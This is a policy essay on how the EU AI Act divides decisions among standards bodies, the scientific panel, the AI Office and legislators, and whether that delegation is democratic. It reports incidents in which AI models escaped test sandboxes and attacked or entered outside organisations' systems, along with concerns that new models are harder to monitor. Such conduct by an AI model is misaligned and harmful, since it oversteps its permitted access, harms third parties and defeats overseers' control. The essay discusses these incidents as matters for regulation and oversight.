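The Commission wanted the standards by the end of April 2025, more than a year before the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. JTC 21 missed that deadline by a wide margin. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted "exceptional" measures to speed up the work, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They allowed a standard to be published after a positive vote at the public-enquiry stage, without the usual second vote, and assigned a small group of experts to finish the most delayed drafts. Both measures give people outside that group fewer chances to object.

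A month later the Commission proposed that the duties for Annex III uses start six months after it decided that adequate standards or other support were available, and those for AI in regulated products twelve months after. Even without such a decision, the duties would have started on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively at the latest.

That decision would have involved a value judgment. Some standards are better than none, but companies would still want more time, so the Commission would have had to weigh legal certainty for providers against protection for the people their systems are used to assess. Parliament and the Council would not have voted on the decision.

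Parliament and the Council removed this mechanism and made the two latest possible start dates fixed, so they took back the decision about when the duties start. But they took both dates from the Commission's proposal, and they moved the original deadline only because the standards and other preparations were late. They also gave up the possibility of an earlier start. If the Commission had declared the standards ready in January 2027, its proposal would have protected job applicants starting that July, five months sooner than the law now does. The benefit of fixed dates is that everyone knows them in advance and the Commission can't change them.

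The standards bodies can no longer postpone the duties on high-risk systems by finishing their standards late. They still control which standards providers will have when the duties begin, and the legislators left the decisions about accuracy and bias with them.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a general reform of standard-setting. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, set clearer deadlines and clarify when it may use common specifications. Parliament and the Council still have to agree to the reform, and it will probably come too late to help JTC 21. The draft on bias went out for comment only fourteen months before the duties for hiring software begin. If the final version is late, providers will have to test for bias without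 it, or the legislators will have to move the date again.

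## The scientific panel, the AI Office and the limits of expert advice

The experts on the scientific panel advise the AI Office on general-purpose models, and the Office decides. Their position is weaker than that of standards committees, which write texts that gain legal effect. A recommendation from the panel changes nothing until somebody acts on it, whereas a decision to fine a company or take its model off the market changes the company's legal position, and the company can challenge that decision in court.

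The panel's advice can still strongly influence decisions. An official who can't tell whether a safety test was sound will hesitate to overrule sixty experts who can. But the official controls which company documents the experts see, and may close the matter after hearing them.

### Who sits on the panel

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68* requires the Commission to set up the panel by implementing act and to choose its members for their up-to-date scientific or technical expertise. The resulting rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), cap the panel at 60 members with renewable two-year terms. Each country in the EU or the wider European Economic Area should have between one and three nationals on it, if suitable people apply, and nationals of those countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats. The Commission filled all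 60 seats. On the membership list that the European Commission publishes, 11 experts come from elsewhere, including Canada, the United States and China, one fewer than the maximum.

Panel members may not work for an AI provider during their term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and their declarations of interest are public. These rules protect the panel from companies more than from the Commission. The Commission picks the members, decides whether to renew them, appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation and supplies the secretariat, which has to agree to the panel's rules of procedure. It also pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so they are not paid for preparing a warning on their own initiative.

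The panel's main tasks are to warn the Office about systemic risks, advise it on classifying and evaluating models, and help national authorities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it, and most members are academics. The members include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped lead the drafting of the code of practice. They know unusually well what each measure in the code was for, but they may also have to advise on whether their own text works.

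The rules allow for experts on fundamental rights "as appropriate". The Commission's description of the panel's expertise mentions cyberattacks, misuse, risk assessment and the measurement of compute, but not fundamental rights. Some members are lawyers or ethicists, so the subject isn't missing. Still, the panel will probably find it easier to recognise a dangerous hacking ability than a pattern of discrimination. The code's drafters had already included hacking in their main list of risks but left out discrimination.

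### From a suspicion to an answer

The panel's strongest instrument is the qualified alert. *Article 90*, as published by the European Commission, lets the panel send one if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic-risk status. The table shows the procedure for an alert.

| Step | Who decides | What they have to judge |
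|---|---|---|
| Members start preparing an alert | The members themselves | Which risks to examine |
| If they need a company's documents, the member in charge (the rapporteur) asks for them | A third of the panel (20 of 60), then the AI Office | Whether the request is necessary and proportionate |
| The panel votes on the alert | A majority of all members (31 of 60) | Whether the suspicion is strong enough and the risk concrete enough |
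| The AI Office assesses the alert within two weeks | The AI Office | Whether to use its powers or close the alert |
| If it wants to act, the Office informs the AI Board | Nobody; the Board can't stop it | Nothing |
| The Commission takes a measure | The Commission, with three panel members advising | Which measure, and how strict |

The panel's vote on whether to send an alert is partly a value judgment. Suppose all 60 experts agree that a model creates a one-in-200 chance each year of an attack that shuts down a hospital network. Thirty of them consider that enough for an alert, and the other thirty would wait for better evidence. The panel then sends no alert, although nobody disagrees about the facts. If one of the members who preferred to wait changed sides, the Office would receive an alert but would know no more about the model than before.

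Confidentiality makes the vote harder. Only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, may see documents the Office obtains from a company. This protects trade secrets, but an alert based on those documents needs the votes of at least 28 people who haven't read them and have to trust the three colleagues who have.

The Office has the most freedom when the alert arrives. It can ask the panel for more information, and the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel supplies it, so this stage may take considerably longer than two weeks. The Office must give the panel its reasons for refusing a request for company documents, but the rules don't require it to give reasons for closing an alert.

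Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. The Act's preamble sounds stricter. According to Mishcon's *Recital 163*, alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but a recital can't turn the Commission's power into a duty. Thirty-one experts can make the Office read their warning and decide what to do with it, but they can't make it investigate.

### The panel's first six months

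The panel does not appear to have issued a qualified alert so far. The Commission hasn't announced one or mentioned one in its accounts of the panel's work. An unpublished alert is possible, because the rules requiring the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations don't cover alerts. The panel has also had little time to issue one. The Commission appointed it in June 2026, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*, the power to issue alerts only took effect on 2 August.

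So far the panel has mostly helped with inquiries that the Commission had already begun. These concerned the Hugging Face hack, which OpenAI disclosed in July, and Anthropic's report that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Commission vice-president Virkkunen about loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI that improves itself. By then the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's news agency report *KI-Angriffe* (2026), published the same day.

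After the meeting, the panel contributed questions to these requests, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, explain whether the EU was affected, and describe what they had changed as a result. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk notes. The experts are useful here because an official without technical training might not know which logs to ask for or notice an evasive answer.

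The panel met again on 23 November, in person for the first time. Members discussed their initial work in five fields:

- evaluations
- cyber risk
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control

The AI Office presented the priorities on which it wants scientific input and invited members to propose their own topics. Three of the five fields match risks on the code's main list. A fourth combines the last risk on that list, manipulation, with "socio-technical" risks, which could include discrimination.

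An alert about the summer's incidents would have given the Commission little new information, since the companies had already disclosed them. Alerts will matter more when the Office doesn't know about a danger, or knows and would rather not deal with it. In the second case, an alert at least forces the Office to decide whether to act, though it may decide not to and not disclose its reasons.

### Does the law reach a test that went wrong?

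Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In his Euronews report on the inquiry, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

The legislators exempted research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission's best counterargument is that Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. A provider that already has systemic-risk models on the market and runs a dangerous experiment may therefore have broken its duty to assess risk. But a company could object that this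 reading leaves very little of the exemption, at least for the largest developers.

Computer scientists can explain how an AI agent escaped its sandbox and whether a better one would have contained it, but what the legislators meant by exempting research is a legal question for the Commission and eventually for the Court of Justice.

The Commission may soon have to take a position. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

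### A regulator inside the Commission

The legislators did not give the AI Office the independence of the European Central Bank (ECB). The EU treaties forbid the ECB to take instructions from governments or other EU institutions, and its executive board members serve a single eight-year term, so they do not have to please anyone to win reappointment. The AI Office's staff are Commission officials who answer to a director-general and, above that, to Virkkunen. The commissioners, whom national governments propose and Parliament approves, can set the Office's priorities and budget. The legislators could have created an independent agency, though the *Meroni* doctrine would have required them to define its discretion more tightly.

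The arrangement allows some democratic control. Parliament can summon Virkkunen to explain why her officials have or haven't acted, and it can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds majority. Neither Parliament nor national governments can order the Office to open a case, although governments can complain to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, who needs their goodwill on many other matters.

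The Office faces political pressure from several directions. Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament from von der Leyen's party, complained this autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by Uuk, fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, and the commissioners had yet to decide whether to regulate more, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. The US government opposes international regulation of AI, and most of the companies that the Office supervises most closely are American.

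The Commission also wants the companies' cooperation. In her State of the Union speech on 16 September, von der Leyen backed a slowdown in AI development and promised to convene the AI labs to discuss how public authorities could help them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*). Some Commission officials may therefore be asking a company to cooperate on a voluntary slowdown while others prepare to fine it. Unlike a central bank, the AI Office has no legal right to keep its decisions separate from this kind of negotiation.

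Public statements can also constrain the Office. Virkkunen declared on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). In September, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) had found that legal experts questioned how far the Commission's powers over such incidents extended. If the Office's lawyers now concluded that the research exemption covered the incidents, they would contradict their own commissioner. This does not prove that anyone has told the Office to open or drop a case, but outsiders would have difficulty finding out if someone had.

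### What the Office can do to a company

The Office can use its enforcement powers over models in stages, starting with demands for documents and information. A company can be penalised for giving misleading answers or for refusing a request, which Stan (2026) describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models* as a separate ground for a fine. If the documents don't settle whether the company complies, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. It may appoint outside experts to do this, including members of the scientific panel. If it appoints a panel member, the Commission must check whether the evaluation would compromise that member's current task on the panel and, if so, give that task to someone else.

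Under Article 93, the Commission may require a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It may also restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". That condition is looser even though the measures are harsher, but courts would expect any recall to be proportionate. A Commission spokesman, asked about OpenAI's agents in September, said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding before closing the case, so the Commission has to weigh a quick promise against a slower ruling on what the company did wrong.

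The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

These powers are extensive, but few people are available to use them. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If half of them only tested models, in teams of six, and each test took three months, they would complete 12 tests a year. Epoch AI had already found 33 models above the compute threshold by mid-2025.

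### Choosing whom to investigate

The Office therefore has to choose its cases. In August it sent its first requests about security only to some of the most advanced developers. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen explained that the Office had already been in close contact with others. The Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It approached those that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

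Evidence can settle some of these choices. If a company ignores a letter, for example, the Office has an obvious reason to send another. Other choices require ranking harms. If the Office can spare only one team, it might have to choose between examining an agent that escaped from a laboratory and did limited damage and examining a popular chatbot that gives women worse medical advice than men. The scientific panel could estimate how likely each problem is to recur and how many people it would affect, but it has no special authority to decide which problem should get the team.

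Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test, in much the same way as the other two developers' models. The Commission's public statements about its questions on loss of control name OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google. There may be a good reason for this. Google may have answered informally, or its model may have misunderstood the limits of the test rather than broken out of it. But the Commission hasn't explained the difference, and neither Parliament nor the panel can require it to.

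### Deciding what counts as a good evaluation

Under the code of practice, providers often have to bring in outside evaluators, so somebody must decide which evaluators are good enough. In July 2026 the AI Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop, and in October it published the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and on their independence, meaning freedom from a provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

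A score of this kind has to weigh qualifications against independence. In a hypothetical example, evaluator X has tested every leading model but earns most of its income from the companies that built them. It gets 9 out of 10 for qualifications and 4 for independence. Evaluator Y takes no money from developers but has less experience, so it gets 6 and 8. If both qualities count equally, Y wins by 7 to 6.5. If qualifications count for 70%, X wins by 7.5 to 6.6. Specialists can argue about whether X deserves its 9, but the weights depend on whether you worry more about an evaluator missing a danger or playing it down.

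The Office chose the workshop's participants through a public call, judging their experience in evaluating models and the "quality of thought leadership in AI governance". Professional evaluators know what a good evaluation requires, but they also have an interest in the result, because the Office might later use the criteria to score their own organisations. The Office describes the published report as its current view, which may change. Nobody has a vote on the report, because it isn't a delegated act or even a set of formal guidelines, but a provider choosing an evaluator has strong reason to consider it.

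A second workshop, planned for January 2027, raises harder choices. The European Commission's *Call for participants* concerns "embedded" evaluators, who would have much the same access as an employee to a company's internal models, systems and staff over an extended period. The Office asks what they should see, who should grade them, what they may publish, and on what grounds a company could delay or redact their findings. An evaluator who warns the public that a model can help with a cyberattack might also tell criminals which model to use. It seems wrong to let evaluators publish everything or nothing, and experience from past evaluations won't show exactly where between the two to set the limit.

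### What the Board and the forum can block

Member states follow this work through the AI Board. The Office must inform the Board before acting on a qualified alert and consult it before evaluating a model, and the Commission must take "utmost account" of its opinion when assessing whether a code is adequate. The Board can't veto any of these steps. Until now, a representative of the country holding the Council presidency has chaired it, but on 18 November the Board endorsed new rules under which it will elect a chair for two years (European Commission, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*, 2026). This may give the Board more continuity, though it doesn't add to its powers.

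Governments have more say in the separate committee that votes on implementing acts. That committee voted on the rules for the scientific panel in 2025. The Commission has since drafted another implementing act, on how it will run cases about AI systems rather than models. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the draft's safeguards on access to case files but asks for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information. Member states can therefore influence the procedure for a case but have no vote on whether the Commission opens one or what it decides.

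The advisory forum has even less influence. On 16 November its members elected two co-chairs, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, represents commercial views. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who had criticised the code's drafters for downgrading discrimination, represents non-commercial views. At the same meeting the AI Office suggested AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for the forum's advice.

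Under Article 67, the advisory forum writes opinions when the Commission or the Board asks for them and publishes an annual report. It can't block a decision or issue a qualified alert. If its members believed that companion chatbots were harming lonely people across the EU, they could say so in the annual report or try to persuade 31 members of the scientific panel to send an alert.

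## Whether this division of decisions can be defended

No voter elected the panel members, officials, standards experts and company risk officers who fill in the AI Act. That alone doesn't make the arrangement undemocratic. Voters in most countries don't elect judges or central bankers either, and few people want ministers to set interest rates a month before an election. The best argument for the way the Act divides decisions has four premises and a conclusion:

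1. Elected bodies should choose the ends of policy.
2. Choosing the means takes expertise and speed that elected bodies lack.
3. In the AI Act, Parliament and the Council fixed the ends and delegated only the means.
4. They can correct or take back what they delegated.
5. The delegation is therefore democratic.

Almost nobody disputes the premise that elected bodies should choose the goals. Each of the other three premises holds for some decisions under the Act but not others.

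### What the advocates of delegation require

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone is probably the best-known European defender of regulators whom voters can't remove. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, argues that governments should make such regulators more accountable without reducing their independence. His main reason is that independence makes policy promises more credible. A government may promise a power company stable prices, then force them down once the company has built its plant and can't move it. A regulator that doesn't have to win the next election can keep the promise more easily. Majone doesn't base his case on expertise, since politicians write very detailed tax laws and can hire experts when they need them.

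Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, accepts the argument from credibility but limits it much more tightly. Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, would let legislators hand a task to an independent agency only under these conditions:

- The public has broadly settled what the task is for.
- Politicians would have trouble sticking to that purpose themselves.
- The agency won't have to make big choices about basic values or about who gains and who loses.

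Legislators must also set an objective clear enough for outsiders to check whether the agency is meeting it. Tucker explains in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that central bankers care about their professional reputation, and that a public target makes this reputation depend on doing the job they were given. This works only if people can tell whether they hit the target.

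The AI Act's delegates fit this model badly. The AI Office answers to a commissioner, so it is more democratically accountable than a central bank but can't make the kind of promise that Majone and Tucker value. Standards committees and AI companies are well insulated from voters, but they aren't held to a public target. Everyone can see that a central banker has failed if inflation reaches 10%, whereas a company's risk officer can accept a fivefold rise in some danger and still meet the target the company set for itself.

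Tucker's conditions also separate issues that the legislators treated alike. Nearly everyone agrees that AI shouldn't help people make pathogens, so an expert body could pursue that goal once somebody has decided how much risk is acceptable. People disagree about what makes a hiring program fair, so under Tucker's conditions legislators shouldn't give that question to any independent body, even an expert one.

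### Do the means need experts?

Some of these decisions plainly require technical expertise. No parliamentary committee could design a test of whether a model can break into a power grid. But that is a reason to ask experts for advice, and Tucker points out that expert bodies could publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians.

Critics usually object that experts' decisions involve value judgments. The experts who drafted the code of practice had to rank sudden disasters against slow discrimination, and an engineer who picks one measure of accuracy has decided how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing a cancer. Defenders can reply that politicians would make these choices less well, since a minister who doesn't understand error rates may not realize that a program with high accuracy can still be useless.

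That is a reason for experts to explain the options and their consequences to a minister, including what each error rate means for patients, but not for them to make the choice.

The claim about expertise also depends on where the experts work. Gardhouse and colleagues put pay for senior technical roles at about $52,000 to $109,000 at the AI Office and $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute. AI companies pay far more than either. The code's chairs wanted the Office's safety unit to have 100 staff, but it has fewer than 50. Much of the expertise that justifies delegation is therefore in the companies, which have an interest in what is decided.

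The record on speed is mixed, and only the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models were clearly faster than legislation. The Commission finished them about three months after opening the consultation. The code took its drafters nine months, and the standard on bias is still a draft after more than three years. Parliament and the Council took eight months to pass the 2026 amendment, but they were amending an existing law, and the original Act took them three years.

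### Did the legislators fix the ends?

The legislators set precise limits when they chose the banned practices, the eight areas in which a use can be high-risk, the starting dates and the maximum fines. Where the Commission or a standards body works inside those limits, it is reasonable to say that it chooses the means to the legislators' ends.

But "a high level of protection" is hardly a goal until somebody sets the level. Tucker criticises similar vagueness in American law. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to leave an "adequate margin of safety" and energy regulators to keep charges "just and reasonable", so the agencies had to work out their own purposes. The AI Act's "appropriate" accuracy and "acceptable" risk are similarly vague. *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of Tucker's book in The American Interest, says of an American agency with conflicting goals that Congress's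 delegation of the underlying issues does not solve them but "merely relocates them".

A defender could cite the European Central Bank as a precedent for a code that leaves the level of risk open, but the bank's choice is easier to check. The EU treaties require the bank to maintain price stability without defining the term, and the bank chose its own target of 2% inflation. It published that single number, and anyone can check its performance against it every month, whereas under the code each company chooses its own limit for each risk and the public may see only a summary.

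Majone offers a more sympathetic explanation for vague laws, which is that legislators have limited time and find it harder to agree the more they spell out who will lose and who will benefit. If Parliament and the Council had insisted on a number for every risk, there might have been no AI Act. He also reports a less flattering theory, that legislators delegate broadly to avoid blame for the results. Both explanations could be true here, but the level of acceptable risk would still be a question of ends rather than means.

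### Can the legislators take decisions back?

The strongest tool Parliament and the Council have, short of a new law, is the power to block a delegated act, but they seldom use it. Kaeding (2017), in *Overriding the European Commission's rulemaking*, counted 545 delegated acts between December 2009 and April 2017. Parliament vetoed six and the Council two, about 1.5% of the total. In another 27 cases, members of Parliament tried to veto an act and failed, 16 times in committee and 11 in the full chamber.

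Parliament's successful vetoes show that it can spot a value judgment in a technical text. It vetoed rules on baby food because members thought the Commission would allow too much sugar. It also vetoed a definition of "engineered nanomaterials", which affects what shoppers learn from food labels. In 2024 it again blocked a definition of that term, by 388 votes to 188 (HowTheyVote.eu, *Objection pursuant to Rule 111(3)*, 2024).

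The veto may constrain the Commission even if it is rarely used. Kaeding and Stack (2016), in *A dearth of legislative vetoes*, argue that most of the control comes from the threat of a veto, because the Commission changes drafts in advance to avoid public fights with Parliament. The United States Congress had a similar veto for almost fifty years and rarely used it either. This explanation is plausible, but vetoes would also be rare if most members never read the drafts. Kaeding and Stack acknowledge that the bargaining often happens in private, and they ask whether it mainly helps lobbyists who know which member to call. The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*, which covers 2019 to 2024, notes a high number of early non-objections, or advance promises not to use the veto.

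A threat to block a decision only works where there is a veto. The table compares ways of stopping or undoing some of the main decisions under the Act.

| Decision | Who can block it in advance | Who can undo it later |
|---|---|---|
| Banning a practice | Parliament or the Council | The legislators, by amending the law; the Court of Justice |
| Moving the compute threshold | Parliament or the Council | The Commission, by a new delegated act; the legislators; the Court |
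| Writing common specifications | The member states' committee | The Commission; the Court |
| Giving a standard legal effect | Nobody outside the Commission | The Commission, if Parliament or a member state objects; the Court |
| Issuing guidelines | Nobody outside the Commission | The Commission; courts, but only in the course of another dispute |
| Finding a code adequate | Nobody outside the Commission | The Commission; courts, indirectly at best |
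| Accepting the risk of a new model | Nobody outside the company | The AI Office, if it takes action |
| Declining to investigate a company | Nobody outside the Commission | The Commission, if it changes its mind |

Parliament can object to common specifications in a resolution under Rule 115 of its Rules of Procedure (European Parliament, 2025), but it cannot block them.

The compute threshold is the main case where a large value judgment is subject to a strong control. Otherwise, the controls are mostly weaker where the discretion is wider. Parliament can veto an update to the classification codes for testing bodies, but not a finding that a code of practice adequately protects the public from catastrophe.

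### What courts, the Ombudsman and reviews can do

Courts may have to consider texts that don't formally bind anyone. In *Grimaldi* (C-322/88), decided in 1989, a migrant worker in Belgium relied on Commission recommendations about occupational diseases. The Court of Justice held that the recommendations gave him no enforceable rights, but that national judges had to take them into consideration. It also held that national courts could ask it to rule on the validity of such texts.

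In *Belgium v Commission* (C-16/16 P), decided in 2018, the Belgian government challenged a Commission recommendation on online gambling, arguing that the Commission was using a non-binding text to make rules it had no power to make. The Court refused to hear the challenge because the recommendation had no binding effects, so it never ruled on Belgium's argument. If a government claimed that the Commission had legislated through its AI guidelines, the Court would probably refuse to hear the case for the same reason.

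Guidelines can still be challenged indirectly, through national courts. In 2021 the Court of Justice reviewed guidelines from the EU's banking authority at a French court's request, although the banks' federation couldn't have challenged them directly. The Court checked whether the authority had stayed within its powers and upheld the guidelines. It could review the AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems in a similar way, since disputes about those systems will often reach national courts.

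The division is harder to defend for general-purpose models because only the Commission enforces the rules on them. A provider that finds the Commission's guidelines too strict can wait for a fine and contest it, but someone who finds them too lax has no fine to contest. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act gives individuals no right to sue over a breach, though they may have a claim under another law, such as copyright. Courts are therefore much better placed to correct the Commission for asking too much of companies than for asking too little.

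The European Ombudsman will look at complaints of the second kind, but can't impose a remedy. If she finds maladministration, the institution has three months to give its opinion, and she then reports to Parliament. In the disputes over energy figures and standards, the Ombudsman made suggestions to the Commission, which it was free to decline.

The legislators also built reviews into the law. As adopted in 2024, Article 112 requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the prohibitions or the list of high-risk uses. By August 2028 the Commission must assess whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and by August 2029 it must report on the whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate AI agency. Parliament's researchers track whether the Commission meets duties of this kind, and their 2024 checklist was the ninth since 2014 (EPRS, 2024).

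These reviews are useful because they make the Commission report in writing by a fixed date. But the yearly review covers only the two lists over which legislators already have the most control. It doesn't cover the compute threshold, the code or the level of risk that companies accept. The Commission, which writes the reports, also decides whether to propose a new law. Parliament can ask for a proposal, but the Commission may refuse as long as it explains why.

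The best evidence for the defence is that Parliament and the Council took decisions back in 2026. They banned a practice that the code's drafters had left to companies, and they replaced the Commission's flexible starting date with fixed ones. They did this through a bill that the Commission had chosen to introduce, which limits their power, but they added the ban themselves.

### Three different complaints

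People who want more legislative control object that Parliament and the Council left the political questions unanswered. Tucker concludes that technocrats should retreat somewhat and elected legislators "need to step up". In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) considers the Act the most democratically authorised AI law in the world but rates its legitimacy as "strained", partly because standards bodies turn ideas such as fairness into specifications without comparable authorisation. He stresses that these are one analyst's ratings. *Rethinking the constitutional architecture of EU executive rulemaking* makes the most ambitious proposal, which is to merge the treaty articles on delegated and implementing acts and give both Parliament and the Council a veto over everything made under the new article. Parliament could then block common specifications, but not guidelines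 or codes, and every member state would have to ratify the treaty change.

Tucker has a more modest suggestion that suits the laboratory incidents of 2026. He thinks an agency should consult legislators before using its powers in a way they never imagined. The Commission could ask Parliament and the Council whether they want the research exemption to cover a model that escapes from a test. Their answer wouldn't settle what the existing text means, but they could amend it.

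People who want more independent expertise fear nearly the opposite. Majone (2000), in *The Credibility Crisis of Community Regulation*, warned that the Commission was becoming more political as Parliament gained influence over it, and that companies and consumers would stop trusting it to apply rules evenly. He wanted independent European agencies modelled on the medicines agency. From 1975, a drug company with approval in one country could ask others to recognise that approval, but national regulators objected to each other's decisions almost routinely. After the EU set up the agency in 1993, the scientists on its committees, who came from those same regulators, grew more independent because they wanted an international reputation for good work.

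Majone also observed early on that European safety laws were often too general to apply without technical standards, so standards that were voluntary in law became binding in practice. He proposed that public agencies set the important values. For AI, a public body with its own scientists would then set the pass mark for an accuracy test, instead of a private committee.

An agency would make it harder for a commissioner to drop a case during trade talks. But it wouldn't answer Tucker's objection, because its scientists would have no better claim than a standards committee to decide how much unfairness is tolerable. The medicines agency partly avoids this problem because it publishes an opinion and the Commission formally grants the approval, although the Commission nearly always follows the advice. Majone also later came to think that the Commission does so much besides regulating that it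 needs more legitimacy than a body with one narrow task, which is a further argument for taking the AI Office out of the Commission.

The remaining critics think lawmakers and standard-setters are settling too much too soon. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that some legal uncertainty is necessary because nobody yet knows how to turn a word like "robust" into a test. In their account, developers try something, auditors and authorities see how it works, and the Commission uses their reports to improve the rules. If a standard sets the wrong test in 2027, companies will spend years optimising for it. On this view, the Act's open-ended terms are a strength, and regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under official supervision, are the place to work out what those terms mean.

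This is a good argument about tests, but uncertainty also causes problems. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research from 2023, before the Act was final, in which experts couldn't firmly classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. Officials also learn different things from experience about means and ends. After five years of sandboxes, they may know exactly how often a hiring program wrongly rejects disabled applicants, but they still won't have learned what error rate is acceptable, and applicants will have been wrongly rejected in the meantime.

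### Writing a risk tolerance into the law

The remedy that best fits the defenders' principles is for Parliament and the Council to state how much risk they will accept. Tucker recommends this for banking. Regulators can't make a financial system perfectly safe, and making it safer may slow growth, so politicians should choose or approve how severe a shock the system must survive. Supervisors would then work out what that requires of each bank.

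For AI, the scientific panel could prepare several options for each major risk and estimate what each option would cost and prevent. The legislators would pick one, and the AI Office would translate it into tests and revise them as models changed. Every new Parliament could vote on the choice again.

Nobody can estimate some of these risks well, so a falsely precise figure might be worse than the word "acceptable". Legislators may also choose a lax figure, which companies could then use to defend themselves. A single number would be crude for discrimination, but legislators could at least decide which kind of error matters most, a choice the draft standard leaves to providers. For instance, they could require that a hiring program not reject qualified people from one group more often than from another, even if this makes its recommendations less reliable.

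Parliament and the Council could also set limits within which others may make changes. Rost praises a similar scheme at the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves in advance a range of changes that a manufacturer may make to an AI medical device. Under the AI Act, the legislators could let the Commission set the compute threshold anywhere between 10^25 and 10^26 operations without an objection period, and keep any change outside that range for themselves. The Commission could then act within weeks.

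### A veto over codes

Parliament and the Council could give themselves three months to object before the Commission's approval of a code took effect. Under that rule, providers could not have relied on the 2025 code until about 1 November, thirteen weeks after their duties began, so the drafters would have needed an earlier deadline.

A veto would probably be most useful as a threat. The negotiators who protested when discrimination was dropped from the main list could only write a letter. If Parliament had held a veto, the chairs would have had to consider whether the letter's signatories could find the 361 votes to use it. A veto would probably be less useful against small defects. Sergey Lagodinsky was unlikely to persuade half of Parliament to reject an entire safety code over one blank box for energy use, and the record on delegated acts suggests that few members would have tried.

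The change would also make the code more like law, so companies might be less willing to help write it, and Meta would have better grounds to complain that a voluntary text had become compulsory. But the Commission already measures companies against the code whether they sign it or not. Since the code has that much influence, it seems better for an elected body to have a say in it.

### Reasons, and a wider circle of people to give them to

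Majone says a duty to give reasons is the simplest and most effective way to improve accountability. Courts, journalists and rival experts can challenge the reasons given. He cites British utility regulators of the 1990s as a warning, because the law gave them an incentive to keep their criteria too vague for judges to review.

A useful reason would state the trade-off. A standards committee that recommends a test without requiring it would explain whose costs it had weighed against whose protection. The Commission would do the same when it found a code adequate or closed a qualified alert, and once a year it would explain why it had left the compute threshold unchanged. The Commission could start now, without a new law. Officials may write reasons that have little to do with why they decided, and published reasons give nobody the power to reverse a bad decision, but they do make it much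 easier to see that someone has made one.

Citizen panels would bring in people who have no stake in the industry. The Commission has run several since 2022, including one on virtual worlds, usually with about 150 people chosen at random from across the EU. Participants hear from experts, deliberate over a few weekends and make recommendations. This suits questions where the facts are reasonably clear and the difficulty lies in weighing values. A panel could learn in a morning how a melanoma detection program makes mistakes, then spend its time on how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer.

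Ordinary consultations reach a narrower public. The Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for assessing how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. Uuk reports that organisations required to make the assessment will have to use this template. Companies, lawyers and campaign groups will probably send most of the replies. But a panel of 150 has no mandate, and whoever writes its questions and picks its experts can influence the result. Its advice would be most valuable to legislators about to set a risk tolerance, because voters could ask them at the next election why they had followed or ignored it.
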